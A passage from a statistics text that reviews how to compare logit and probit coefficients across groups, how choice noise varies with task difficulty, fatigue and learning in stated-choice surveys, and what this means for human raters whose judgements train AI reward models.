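At face value, each extra article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 3.5% for women. The two coefficients differ significantly at the 5% level. However, every coefficient is smaller for women, which is what extra residual variation would produce, so the gap may not mean that departments gave women less credit for their work. Allison thought that women's careers in that period were more varied than men's, so unmeasured factors may have mattered more for their promotion.

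Allison's first test works like the Swait–Louviere test, but with a separate intercept for each group because their base rates of promotion may differ. The estimated relative scale for women was 0.74, which means their residual standard deviation was about 35% larger than men's. The log-likelihood was −836.28 for the pooled model and −832.73 for the separate models combined. Twice the difference is 7.10, which with four degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.13, so Allison did not reject equal effects. Without the adjustment for residual variation, the statistic is 11.6 with five degrees of freedom, just above the 5% threshold of 11.07.

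In the second test, Allison let the effect of articles differ between men and women and kept the other latent effects equal. The estimates were 0.072 for men and 0.041 for women, and the difference was no longer significant at the 5% level. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the adjusted estimate for women is still more than 40% below the one for men, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.065 to 0.003. Within that interval, an article could have had almost no effect on a woman's chances or as much effect as it had on a man's.

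The second test also depends on which effects the analyst holds equal. If only the effect of prestige is equal, the relative scale is 0.86 and an article was worth 54% as much to women as to men. If only the effect of college selectivity is equal, the relative scale is 0.26 and an article was worth 1.8 times as much to women. The selectivity coefficient for women is very imprecise, so the second result is not a reliable estimate. Allison held the other four coefficients equal, which makes the estimate more stable, but acknowledged that there is no foolproof way to decide from the data which effects are equal.

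Allison acknowledged that neither of these tests can detect a difference that is the same for every variable, a limitation they share with the Swait–Louviere test. An earlier study of the same scientists gives some support to the residual-variation explanation. Its models used many more explanatory variables, and men's coefficients in them were not systematically larger than women's.

### Modelling the residual variance

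Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models to Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, argues that Allison's method can have serious problems and that researchers should not follow his advice to use it routinely. According to Mood's summary of the main objection, the first test can wrongly indicate a difference in residual variation when several effects really do differ between the groups in the same direction.

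Williams proposes a broader class, heterogeneous choice models, which have two equations. The choice equation contains the variables that affect the outcome, x, and the variance equation contains the variables that affect the residual standard deviation, z:

P(yes) = F(x·β / exp(z·γ))

Here F is the logistic function or the cumulative normal distribution. Allison's model is the special case in which z contains only an indicator for women. In the biochemist data, γ would be about 0.30, because exp(0.30) is 1.35. An analyst can add other variables to z, such as income if richer people's outcomes are harder to predict. The model compares latent effects after adjusting for the estimated residual variation, so it assumes that both equations contain the right variables in the right form.

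With this flexibility, the models still need an outside assumption. If every effect in the choice equation can differ between men and women, the data contain no information about γ. Mood, citing Luke Keele and David Park, concludes that these models cannot really solve the problem for a yes-or-no outcome, and only give different estimates under different assumptions about functional form.

Models that estimate each group's residual variation work better when the outcome has three or more ordered categories, such as "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". If both groups place the boundaries between categories at the same values of the latent variable y*, the distance between two boundaries serves as a common unit. If one group's answers then spread further into the outer categories than its explanatory variables predict, that group has more residual variation. The groups may not share the same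 boundaries, however, because one group may be readier to say "agree" at the same value of y*.

Before the article appeared, Williams (2008) told other users of the statistics program Stata that whether the method was the best approach was "still open to debate". In the same message, Williams suggested a more modest use for it, as a diagnostic. If the variance equation shows a large difference, the analyst can look for a cause, such as a variable that needs a logarithm, and then fit an ordinary model. On the web page for the *oglm* software, Williams passes on a reply from Keele and Park, who thought the model was much easier to specify correctly when the differences clearly come from a set of groups.

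### Comparing probabilities

Another approach, described in *Group comparisons in logit and probit using predicted probabilities* (Long, 2009), compares predicted probabilities instead of latent effects. The analyst uses each group's model to predict the chance of a "yes" at chosen values of the explanatory variables, then tests whether the two predictions differ. These probabilities do not depend on the unit of y*, so the analyst does not need to assume equal effects.

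Long applied this to the same biochemists. In a model with articles as the only explanatory variable, the chance of promotion in a given year for someone with 15 articles was 23% for men and 14% for women, and the difference was clearly significant. The gap was 1.6 percentage points and not significant at 7 articles, but grew to about 45 points at 40 articles. According to Long's coefficients, going from 10 articles to 15 raised a man's chance by about 8 points and a woman's by less than 3.

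Whether an effect is equal across groups has no single answer, because the gap between groups depends on the value of the explanatory variable and, in models with several, on the values of all the others. Long found the largest gaps among highly productive scientists in prestigious departments, but the sample had few women in such departments. An analyst who searches many combinations of values for a significant gap will probably find one, so it is better to choose the combinations in advance.

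Predicted probabilities do not depend on the arbitrary unit of y*, but they do change with real differences in residual variation, so Long's description of them as unaffected by residual variation is true only of the unit. In the earlier probit example, both groups had a latent effect of 1. A one-unit rise in x raises the probability from 50% to 84% in the first group, but only from 50% to 69% in the second, which has more residual variation. Comparing probabilities correctly shows that x makes less difference to outcomes in the second group. Long accepts that it cannot show whether the reason is a weaker latent effect, more residual variation or both.

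Different base rates can also make the change in probability differ between groups. If the logit coefficient is 1 in both groups, a one-unit rise in x takes a group that starts at 50% to 73%, but a group that starts at 5% only to 12.5%.

Mood recommends average marginal effects for many comparisons. The analyst calculates how fast each person's predicted probability rises with x and averages these slopes over everyone in the group. In a logit model, each person's slope is βp(1 − p), where β is the coefficient on x and p is that person's predicted probability. Omitting a cause of the outcome that is unrelated to x makes β smaller but also pulls the predictions towards 50%, where p(1 − p) is largest, and the two changes nearly cancel. In one of Mood's artificial datasets, adding such a variable raised the logit coefficient from 0.63 to 1.01 but changed the average marginal effect only from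 0.143 to 0.142. An ordinary linear regression on the yes-or-no outcome gives almost exactly the same average.

Marginal effects calculated for a person with average characteristics lack this stability. In the same data they rose from 0.157 to 0.251, and in another dataset, where only 14% of outcomes were "yes", they fell from 0.076 to 0.044. But average marginal effects depend on who is in the group, so two groups with the same model can have different averages if their members differ in age or education. A single average also hides any curve in the relationship.

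### Adding a control variable

The residual variance also changes when a researcher adds variables to a model of a single group. To measure how much of an effect a control variable accounts for, researchers often add it to the model and check how far the coefficient for the effect falls. This is sound in linear regression, but in a logit model the added variable also reduces the residual variance, which makes the coefficient larger. The two changes can offset each other, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the control variable is irrelevant.

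*Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit* (Karlson, Holm and Breen, 2009) addresses this problem for nested models, where one model contains all the variables of the other and both use the same sample. The analyst first regresses the control variable on x and keeps the residuals, the part of the control variable that has no linear relation to x. The analyst then compares a model containing x and the control variable with one containing x and the residuals. Both models fit the outcome equally well, so they have the same σ. Any change in the coefficient of x therefore comes from the relation between x and the control variable.

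In Mood's university example, sex is unrelated to IQ, so the residuals contain the same information as sex. The coefficient for IQ would be 0.99 in both models, and the researcher would correctly conclude that sex accounts for none of the effect of IQ. In the naive comparison, the coefficient would have risen from 0.80 to 0.99.

The method assumes that the larger model is correct. The difference it measures is still a latent effect divided by σ, so the method does not make coefficients comparable between men and women. But the share of an effect that the control variable accounts for is a ratio in which σ cancels, so a researcher can compare that share between groups.

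### Which effect does the researcher want?

Mood's article had a large influence, and a follow-up, Mood (2017), in *Logistic regression*, describes a widespread change in how researchers report their results. Others thought the warning went too far. Buis's (2015) reply to Mood, in *Logistic regression*, is subtitled "Why we often can do what we think we can do". Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, accept the mathematics but argue that the problem is mostly imaginary, because most researchers want to know about the outcome itself, not y*.

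In two hypothetical, flawless randomised trials, the treatment raises the success rate from 20% to 60% in group A and from 50% to 80% in group B. The odds ratio is 6 in A and 4 in B, and nobody would object to the conclusion that the treatment did more in A. The comparison is a problem only for a researcher interested in a latent variable, such as underlying health, because the effect on that variable could be larger in B if B has more residual variation.

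Whether a treatment works can depend on which of the two targets is used, because a treatment can raise the average of the latent variable y* and still lower the success rate. Suppose it raises the average from 1 to 1.5 but doubles the residual standard deviation, and success means a y* above zero. By the logit formula, the success rate falls from 73% to 68%.

Kuha and Mills also defend coefficients that change when a researcher adds an unrelated variable. In one of their examples, a treatment raises the success rate from 50% to 67% among men and from 20% to 33% among women. The odds ratio is 2.00 for each sex but 1.86 for both together. All three odds ratios are correct because each describes a different population. Allison had made a related distinction, accepting population averages for description but preferring effects on individuals for questions about causes. In Kuha and Mills's example,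 the treatment also has no single effect on probability, since it raises the success rate by 17 percentage points among men and 13 among women even though their odds ratios are equal.

To find out what researchers study, Kuha and Mills examined 84 articles that cited Mood and had a yes-or-no outcome. None explicitly distinguished the outcome from a latent variable. Most concerned events such as death, marriage or unemployment. In 17% of the articles, a latent variable such as trust or intensity of pain could plausibly have been of interest. In almost all of these, the researchers had measured it on a finer scale and then reduced it to two categories. The sample came from the top of Google Scholar's relevance ranking, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

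For researchers who do care about a latent variable, Kuha and Mills recommend measuring it better. A researcher with at least three separate indicators of the same variable can estimate both the latent effects and the residual variance in each group, provided at least two of the indicators relate to the variable in the same way in both groups. Kuha and Mills argue that statistical constraints such as Allison's only move the untestable assumption to another part of the model.

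Their argument is less reassuring for people who study preferences. Kuha and Mills list choice models among the cases where the latent variable y*, a difference in utility, can be the main interest. Someone who wants to forecast how often two groups of raters will pick an answer can compare probabilities and ignore the dispute, but which group cares more about accuracy is a question about y*.

### Another reading of the variance term

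Tutz (2019), in *Modelling Heterogeneity*, agrees that researchers can interpret these models without believing in y*, but objects that better measurement doesn't help someone who has only yes-or-no data. Tutz keeps the heterogeneous choice model but reinterprets its variance term. Dividing by exp(z·γ) multiplies all the effects by the same factor, which can describe how distinct a group's responses are. This is the behavioural reading of λ.

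The two readings fit the data equally well but can have very different implications. In Allison's example, women's smaller coefficients may reflect more varied careers. Tutz points out that they could also arise if promotion committees formed more distinct opinions about male candidates than about female ones with the same record. If committees attended less closely to everything in women's files, all the women's coefficients would shrink by the same factor. Allison's test would classify this as residual variation, although many people would call it discrimination.

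Tutz also proposes estimating the factor by fitting an ordinary logit model in which every effect can differ between the groups, dropping an interaction that is not significant, and then adding the variance term. In survey data on whether sport is important in people's lives, this gave a simple model in which the effects of age, family size and marital status were all about 38% weaker for women. This model had a better AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, than the model with all the interactions. The AIC values imply a test statistic of about 4.0 with four degrees of freedom for a single common factor, so the data are compatible with a single factor.

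The first step is circular, however, because Tutz treats equal raw coefficients as a sign of equal latent effects. The choice of a common attribute in the Scottish and Swedish survey has the same problem. In the sport data, the raw coefficients for age were almost identical, at −0.029 for men and −0.030 for women. If women's scale was 38% lower, their latent effect of age must have been larger than men's. Under the final model, the similarity is instead due to sampling error. A good fit supports the common factor as a summary of the data, but does not establish that the latent effects are equal.

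*Heterogeneity in General Multinomial Choice Models* (Tutz and Mauerer, 2020) extends the idea to choices among several options, such as parties in an election. If the factor rises with age, older voters have more clear-cut preferences and younger ones choose more randomly. The factor can depend only on characteristics the analyst has measured, so two voters with the same measured characteristics have the same factor.

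### Choosing a comparison

Allison's table is still a standard teaching example. A handout on the subject, Williams, in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, still began with it in a revision of November 2024. The same table can support different conclusions because "do articles matter less for women?" can mean several things. The choice of method should follow from the question:

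| Question | What to compare | What the comparison assumes |
|---|---|---|
| How do the chances of a "yes" differ between groups? | Predicted probabilities at values chosen in advance | The model fits well at those values |
| How much does x change the chances in each group as it is? | Average marginal effects | An average is enough, and differences in group composition may count |
| Do the groups weigh the variables differently relative to each other? | Ratios of coefficients within each group, or Allison's first test | One residual standard deviation within each group |
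| Is one latent effect larger in one group? | Coefficients adjusted for relative scale | At least one other effect is equal, or several indicators or ordered categories work alike in both groups |
| How much of an effect does a control variable account for? | Nested models by the method of Karlson and colleagues | The same sample, and a correct larger model |
| Does one group respond less to everything? | Relative scale | Equal ratios between effects, and outside evidence on whether the cause is noise or weaker effects |

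An analyst may want to study latent effects but have no outside reason to assume that any effect is equal across groups. The analyst can still report the probabilities and the ratios, but neither shows which group has the stronger preference.

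## How task difficulty, fatigue and learning change choice noise

The tests for comparing groups assume a single λ for each group or dataset. But a person may answer the fifteenth question of a survey less carefully than the second, and some questions are harder than others. If λ varies within a dataset, comparing ratios between coefficients can mislead, and two groups with the same tastes can look different because they faced different questions.

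### Letting λ depend on the question

To let λ change from question to question, choice modellers use the heteroscedastic logit, which works like Williams's heterogeneous choice model:

P(i) = exp(λₜVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(λₜVⱼ), with λₜ = exp(γ′zₜ)

V is the modelled utility of an option, t is the question, and zₜ is a list of the question's features, such as its position in the survey, the number of options or a measure of complexity. γ contains a coefficient for each feature. A positive coefficient means less noise, whereas in Williams's version it means more. With two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model with λₜΔu in place of λΔu.

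Suppose the coefficient on the question's position is −0.02. Each additional question then lowers λ by about 2%, so λ is 26% lower at the sixteenth question than at the first. If people would split 75 to 25 between two options at the first question, they would split 69 to 31 at the sixteenth.

The list z can't include a constant, because a constant would multiply every utility by the same number and the taste weights would absorb it. The model therefore estimates only how λ changes between questions. To do this, it assumes that taste weights stay the same throughout the survey, just as the Swait–Louviere test assumes that they are the same across datasets. If people come to care more about price during the survey, the model will attribute part of that change to λ.

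### Why the order of the questions matters

In the bus survey, passengers' coefficients were −0.06 per minute and −0.30 per dollar. In an extreme design, the first half of the questions would vary only travel time, the second half would vary only the fare, and everyone would answer them in that order. If tiredness halved λ in the second half, a model with a constant λ would still estimate −0.06 per minute, but it would estimate −0.15 per dollar instead of −0.30. Passengers would seem willing to pay 40 cents to save a minute instead of 20, because the analyst would mistake the extra noise in their fare choices for caring less about money.

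Shuffling the questions separately for each respondent largely prevents this error, because tiredness then affects all the attributes about equally. Their coefficients shrink by roughly the same factor, so the ratio stays about the same.

A fixed question order also makes it hard to study fatigue. If everyone gets the same first question and it is easy, its high λ will look like an effect of respondents being fresh. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, used only surveys with shuffled questions for this reason, and doubted that most earlier studies of fatigue had done the same.

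Even with shuffled questions, a change in how people answer can look like a change in noise. In one of the surveys that Hess and colleagues analysed, Danish travellers chose between two journeys that differed in time and cost. Among non-commuters, the estimated λ fell from 1 at the first question to 0.35 at the second because many people picked the left-hand journey in the first question. This made their choices easy to predict, so the model estimated a high λ for that question even though travel time had no significant effect on the answers. The drop at the second question could be mistaken for a loss of attention.

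### Effort, complexity and entropy

Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, offer a theory in which λ is a person's ability to choose and depends on both their effort and the complexity of the question. People have limited mental effort and divide it among all the decisions they face. With no effort, all the options look alike and the choice is random. More effort makes the differences between options clearer, while a more complex question makes them harder to see. People put more effort into a choice when getting it right matters more, so they may think harder about choosing a dinner than about choosing a brand of cola.

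Effort is not observable, so Swait and Adamowicz model λ as a function of complexity alone. Their measure of complexity is entropy, which is high when the options are about equally likely to be chosen:

H = −Σⱼ Qⱼ ln Qⱼ

Qⱼ is the logit probability of option j, calculated from the taste weights with λ set to 1. Two options with probabilities of 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33. Two equally likely options have an entropy of 0.69, and six have 1.79. The measure thus combines the number of options with how closely matched they are. It then enters the scale as follows:

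λ = exp(θ₁H + θ₂H²)

The squared term allows λ to rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Swait and Adamowicz expected noise to be greatest at moderate complexity. Easy questions need little effort, and they argued that when the options are nearly identical, people will perceive the options' utilities as nearly identical too.

They fitted the model to ten datasets, four of real choices and six from surveys. In eight of them, letting λ depend on entropy significantly improved the fit, but the direction of the effect varied:

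| Noise as entropy rises | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Highest at middling entropy | Commuting in São Paulo, courier services, apartments, orange juice |
| Falls throughout | Yogurt, moose-hunting sites, two surveys of camp sites |
| No significant effect | Canoeing sites, bundles of orange juice |

The effects can be large. In the orange juice survey, the estimates θ₁ = −3.225 and θ₂ = 2.963 imply that λ was lowest, at 0.42, when entropy was 0.54, and reached 1.82 when entropy was 1.25. Relative to the utility gaps, people chose more than four times as consistently among closely matched juices as they did in moderately easy questions.

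Noise did not simply increase with complexity in any of the ten datasets. Swait and Adamowicz suggest that people may try harder when a question is difficult. The result may also come from how Swait and Adamowicz measured difficulty.

### Does entropy measure difficulty?

In an earlier paper, *The Effect of Choice Environment and Task Demands on Consumer Behavior* (1996), Swait and Adamowicz used a different version of entropy and found nearly the opposite. They calculated the probabilities by giving every attribute equal weight instead of using the estimated taste weights. In six surveys combined, noise was lowest at moderate complexity, with an entropy of about 1.0. The effect was small, since λ there was only about 16% higher than at an entropy of zero.

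Both papers include the moose-hunting survey, and the basic logit model has a log-likelihood of −692.9 in each. In the 1996 paper, θ₁ is 2.04 and θ₂ is −1.74, so hunters are most consistent at an entropy of about 0.6 and become less consistent above that, as the options get closer. In the 1999 paper, the estimates are −2.06 and 2.90, and consistency keeps rising over the survey's entropy range. The 1996 model also included a term for the burden of earlier questions, and its two entropy coefficients were not individually significant. Still, the sign of the complexity effect in these data appears to depend on how the analyst defines complexity.

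If entropy is calculated with equal weights, a question can count as complex even if it is easy for people who care about only one attribute. If it is calculated with estimated weights, it comes from the same utilities that the model uses to predict choices, and for a pair of options it depends only on the size of the utility gap. Letting λ vary with entropy then only changes the curve that links the gap to the choice probability, so any other error in the shape of that curve will look like an effect of complexity.

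A small share of random clicks is enough to make people seem more consistent when the options are close. Suppose λ is 1 in every comparison, but people click at random 4% of the time. They will pick the better option at most 98% of the time, however large the gap. The observed share matches a λ of 0.63 when the gap is 6 and 0.96 when the gap is 0.5. An analyst who fits the entropy model will therefore find higher consistency in close comparisons, although nobody tried harder on them.

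Other researchers have looked for measures of task difficulty that don't rely on estimated utilities. Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, varied five features of the survey, including the number of options, attributes and levels per attribute. All five affected the error variance, but they found no systematic effect on willingness to pay. Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, gave people surveys of different lengths with different numbers of options, and let λ depend on both. DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, also treat the effect of complexity on consistency as a matter of survey design.

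The number of options and attributes may matter less than how the options compare. *Complexity and Accuracy in Consumer Choice* (2001) reports that, with up to seven options and seven attributes, the size of the task did not affect accuracy, but three aspects of how the options related to each other did. *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* asks respondents to rate how hard they found each choice, and the usual complexity measures do not fully explain their ratings. Contu's doctoral thesis on choice experiments notes that researchers have no common definition of complexity, so "complexity" coefficients from different studies may measure different things.

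### When people choose their own difficulty

Analysts using the heteroscedastic logit can also mistake a difference between people for a difference between questions. Burton and Rigby (2012), in *The Self Selection of Complexity in Choice Experiments*, let respondents choose between sets of three, four or six options. About 30% chose the largest sets, and the people with the least noise in their earlier answers were the most likely to do so. An analyst with only the later answers could conclude that adding options makes people more consistent.

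Burton and Rigby propose letting respondents choose how complex a survey they take, because researchers can't easily tell in advance who is able and willing to handle a complex one. That may well reduce noise, but the analyst then has to allow for fixed differences between raters before interpreting the coefficient on the number of options.

Real choices have the same problem. Swait and Adamowicz (1996) combined the moose-hunting survey with records of the hunters' actual trips. The survey offered two sites and the option of staying at home, but some hunters knew of as many as 13 real sites. For real trips, λ rose with entropy. Swait and Adamowicz suggest that hunters who know more sites are also more experienced, so the rise in λ may reflect experience rather than entropy.

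In this example, complexity also affected the comparison between datasets. With one relative scale for the whole survey, λ was significantly lower in the survey than for real trips, by about 24%. When λ could vary with entropy in both sources, the average difference was no longer significant, and the model fitted much better (test statistic 78.4 for six extra parameters). But both versions failed the test of equal tastes, and the version with entropy failed by more (56.6 against 33.8, each with 14 degrees of freedom). Allowing for complexity therefore did not justify pooling the two sources, and neither estimate of the average difference in scale is reliable.

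### The evidence for fatigue

Much of the concern about tired respondents goes back to a 1994 paper by Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly in the journal *Transportation*. In their survey, each person answered up to 16 two-option questions, with an average of 13, and λ fell significantly from earlier questions to later ones. Researchers have often cited this result as a reason to keep surveys short.

Daly also co-wrote *Not bored yet*, which argues that the 1994 result has received too much weight. Hess and colleagues point to the unusual design of the earlier survey. Each person compared random pairs from a set of nine options until the answers implied a complete ranking. The same options kept coming back, which may have bored people. The length of the survey also depended on the answers, so the people who reached the last questions may have differed from those who finished early.

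The 2012 study used five surveys from the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and Australia, which the researchers split into nine samples. Each person answered between 8 and 16 questions. Hess and colleagues ran six tests on each sample:

1. Does the model fit better if each question position has its own λ?
2. Does λ rise or fall over the survey?
3. Does allowing for these differences change willingness to pay?
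4. Does a separate model for each position, with its own taste weights, fit better still?
5. Do the separate models fit better or worse as the survey goes on?
6. After removing differences in λ, do the weights on particular attributes rise or fall?

λ did not generally decline over the sequence of questions. In one sample of drivers in Atlanta, it was 23% higher at the eighth question than at the first, which suggests learning. In another Atlanta sample, it hardly changed. Among non-commuters in Sydney, it rose and fell without a clear trend. For example, it was 0.81 at the fourth question and 1.54 at the fifth. Mixed logit models, which allow tastes to differ between people, showed more significant differences between question positions but no steady decline.

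Allowing λ to vary had almost no effect on willingness to pay. In the first Atlanta sample, an hour of travel time was worth $11.45 with a constant λ and $11.44 with a varying one. The largest change in the value of time was among Danish commuters, from 55.5 to 53.4 kroner an hour, and it was far from significant. Small changes are expected when the order is random, because variation in λ then has little chance to affect one attribute more than another. The results are therefore less reassuring for surveys with a fixed order.

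In the fourth test, for nearly every sample, separate models for each position fitted significantly better than a model in which only λ could vary. By the logic of the Swait–Louviere test, the estimates of λ are therefore compromises between attributes that changed by different amounts. In the third Atlanta sample, for example, drivers became more sensitive to tolls and travel time as the survey went on, even after the adjustment for λ. The economist Charles Plott has argued that people discover their preferences through practice, and Hess and colleagues think something similar may have happened here. The significance levels are only approximate, because the tests did not account for each person answering many questions.

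The fifth test, which does not require equal tastes, also shows little sign of fatigue. Among Sydney commuters choosing between three routes, the typical probability the models assigned to the chosen route rose from about 45% at the first question to 51% at the sixteenth.

### Learning first, then fatigue

People might learn during the first questions and tire later, so a straight line fitted across the whole survey could miss both effects. Several studies that Hess and colleagues review found this pattern, but the timing of the shift from learning to fatigue varied. Caussade and colleagues found learning over the first nine questions, and another study found it over the first six. In a third, learning dominated for the first ten of sixteen questions.

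Other studies in the same review don't fit the pattern. One with 12 questions found lower λ in the second half, and one with eight found neither learning nor fatigue. In a study with 16 questions, answers were least reliable in the middle and most reliable at the very end. A comparison of postal and online surveys found that answers got worse only online.

Swait and Adamowicz (1996) add up the entropy of all the earlier questions, on the theory that hard questions tire people more than easy ones. In a survey about protecting caribou, their estimates imply that λ peaked after one or two questions and then fell sharply, but adding the complexity and burden terms did not significantly improve the fit. In a survey about orange juice, they report that people kept learning through all 16 questions. However, the coefficients they print, when used in their own formula, make λ fall by almost a quarter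 by the time the cumulative entropy reaches 8, and only then recover.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models. Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014), in *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, show that the estimated size of order effects changes when the model allows people to differ in tastes and in λ. A 2012 working paper by Czajkowski and colleagues, based on a survey about managing Polish forests, adds that this matters especially when the analysis uses too few questions per person. Two analysts could therefore draw different conclusions about fatigue from the same answers if one used a simple logit and the other a model with random tastes or scale.

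### Effects in a minority of respondents

An average can also change even if most people don't. In *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015) surveyed 624 people in Ireland and Northern Ireland about saving rare fish in Lough Melvin, a lake on the border. Each person answered 16 questions, choosing between two conservation schemes and doing nothing. The researchers divided the questions into an early phase of eight, a middle phase of four and a late phase of four, because this division generally fitted the data best.

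In a model where everyone changed in the same way, λ was about 12% lower in the late phase than in the middle one, which looks like mild fatigue across the whole sample. A second model divided respondents into seven hidden classes. One class had stable tastes and a stable λ, three had tastes that changed between phases, and three had a λ that changed. This model estimates the size of each class from the answers, without labels for which respondents were tired.

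About two-thirds of respondents belonged to the stable class. About 17% changed their tastes, and a similar share changed their λ. The log-likelihood improved from −7,372 in the model with a common change in λ to −6,993 in the one with classes. The typical amount people would pay to save one species rose from about €25 to about €40, so the treatment of order effects mattered much more here than in the surveys of Hess and colleagues.

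The names "learning" and "fatigue" refer to when people changed, and often don't match the direction of the change. Someone who learns should be noisy at first and consistent later. But among the people whose λ changed, the estimated λ was roughly 15 times higher in the early phase than in the middle one. The people whose tastes changed early had a cost coefficient nearly 40 times as large in the early phase, as if they were deciding almost entirely on cost. These classes may include people who used a simple rule for the first half of the survey and then dropped it. Campbell and colleagues also mention that a change in λ could equally be a change in all the tastes by the same proportion, so the split between the two types of change is uncertain.

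Developers correcting for fatigue should be cautious about applying one curve to all raters. If a third of the raters drift and the rest are stable, a common correction will be too weak for those who drift and will distort the answers of the others.

### Hard comparisons or different people?

Researchers often identify hard comparisons from the combined answers of many people. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si 2026) shows that differences in taste can make a comparison look hard in such data even if no comparison is harder than any other. If A beats B easily and B beats C, then A should beat C at least as easily, because the utility gap is larger. If A beats C only narrowly, A and C may be hard to compare, so that λ is low for that pair, or people may differ in taste.

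The main example comes from an experiment in which 31 people chose between snacks. KitKat beat M&M's with 84% of the choices, and M&M's beat fruit snacks with 58%. KitKat should therefore have beaten fruit snacks with at least 84%, but it got only 61%. If everyone has the same tastes, this could be because chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. The same combined shares could also arise if everyone were completely certain in every comparison, with some people always preferring chocolate, others always preferring fruit, and most people preferring KitKat to M&M's.

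Si works out which combined shares such a mixture of people can produce. With three options, the share who prefer A to B, the share who prefer B to C and the share who prefer C to A must add up to between 1 and 2, because anyone with a consistent ranking has one or two of these three preferences. For the snacks, 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81, so differences in taste are enough to explain the shares. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 would add up to 2.2, which differences in taste alone could not explain.

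Si applied this approach to all the snacks and to a large study of images, in which people judged which of two distorted pictures looked more like the original:

| | Snacks | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of three options | 680 | 22,400 |
| Inconsistent with one set of tastes and equally hard comparisons | 41.8% | 29.8% |
| Inconsistent even if tastes can differ | 0% | 0.1% |

The first of these percentages probably overstates the real conflict, because with 31 people a share can easily be off by nine percentage points. The drop to zero is still informative, because the taste-based explanation is not especially flexible. For groups of five options, it accounted for more of the real data than a model with one set of tastes and comparisons of varying difficulty, even though it could account for only 4.8% of randomly generated patterns and the other model could account for 11.7%.

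Another part of the snack experiment also provides direct evidence that tastes differed. People were asked ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. Of the 31 people, 26 gave the same answer all ten times for fruit snacks and the same answer all ten times for M&M's. Of these 26, nine preferred fruit snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, and six had the opposite preferences.

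Si's result shows that difficulty and disagreement often can't be told apart from combined shares. Some comparisons may still be harder than others, but a low λ for a pair of options is weak evidence that individual raters found the pair difficult. The same caution applies to Swait and Adamowicz's datasets. They assumed that everyone in a dataset had the same tastes, and acknowledged that some of the apparent effect of complexity could come from differences between people.

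### Raters who label AI outputs

The image study resembles how developers collect judgements of AI outputs. Its raters were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, and the original researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to their choices to score each image. The public data include 40 answers for each of 4,800 comparisons but do not identify who gave which answer, so nobody can use them to check whether particular raters became less consistent during the work, or whether a close vote means that raters were unsure or that they disagreed with each other.

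Xing's experiment with rotated bars identifies the participants, who made nearly 1,300 choices each on average, and found a sixfold range in their consistency. This range describes differences between people rather than changes within one person, because a single slope for each participant averages over any learning or fatigue.

The survey evidence on drift comes mostly from surveys with about 16 questions or fewer. The review by Hess and colleagues includes an exception, a 96-question experiment in which λ rose and then fell. Annotators may compare hundreds of answers, so the lack of a general decline in short surveys is weak evidence that they stay equally consistent through a long shift.

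Drift in λ matters most when the material arrives in a fixed order. Suppose annotators compare answers about programming in the morning and answers about medicine in the afternoon, and λ halves by the afternoon. A gap between two answers that produces a 73% majority in the morning produces only a 62% majority in the afternoon. A reward model with a constant λ will learn smaller score differences for the medical answers, even though the annotators' preferences were just as strong.

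To detect this, a developer needs to record who made each comparison, when, and at what position in the session. Shuffling the topics for each annotator separates the effect of topic from that of time of day, and shuffling which answer appears on the left prevents a habit like the Danish travellers' from favouring one model's answers. The developer can then include session position, answer length and topic in z, and check whether the estimated drift remains when tastes can also differ between annotators.

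## Modelling noise that differs from person to person

Some people choose more consistently than others throughout a study, as in Xing's experiment with rotated bars. In a preference survey, where nobody knows the true gaps, these differences in consistency can look like differences in taste. Since 1999, Jordan Louviere, one of the inventors of the test for comparing two datasets, and various co-authors have argued that many of the differences in taste that researchers report are really differences in consistency. Other researchers built models on this idea, and choice modellers still disagree about what those models measure.

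### Louviere's claim

*Formal Choice Models of Informal Choices* (Louviere and Meyer, 2008) illustrates the claim with four types of consumer. Two types care mainly about quality and two mainly about price, and each pair has one noisy type and one consistent type.

| Type | λ | True weights (quality, price) | Coefficients (quality, price) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, cares about quality | 0.6 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.90, −0.30 |
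| Noisy, cares about price | 0.6 | 0.5, −1.5 | 0.30, −0.90 |
| Consistent, cares about quality | 1.9 | 1.5, −0.5 | 2.85, −0.95 |
| Consistent, cares about price | 1.9 | 0.5, −1.5 | 0.95, −2.85 |

An analyst sees only the last column, where no two types look alike. The first and last types seem to agree about quality, with coefficients of 0.90 and 0.95, although one type's true weight is three times the other's. Louviere and Meyer expect such differences in consistency to be common in new markets, where some buyers know the products well and others judge them by the one or two they have tried.

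Their evidence comes from 66 choice experiments in which Louviere and Eagle fitted a separate model to each person. This requires many answers from each person but no assumption about how tastes are distributed in the population. Louviere and Meyer give details for two of the experiments, on flights and pizzas. People whose choices the model predicted badly tended to have coefficients closer to zero, which is what extra noise would produce. On average, the size of a person's prediction errors explained about 16% of the differences in coefficients for flights and 14% for pizzas. For the price coefficients, it explained just over 20%.

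Those figures leave most of the differences unexplained. The relationship is also partly automatic, because small coefficients, whatever their cause, produce predictions close to an even split, which always have large errors.

### Mixed, scaled and generalized logit

In a mixed logit model, each person n has their own coefficients, βₙ, and chooses according to the ordinary logit formula. The analyst doesn't know βₙ, so the model averages over its distribution in the population, f(β):

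P(person n's answers) = ∫ [∏ₜ P(choice in question t | β)] f(β) dβ

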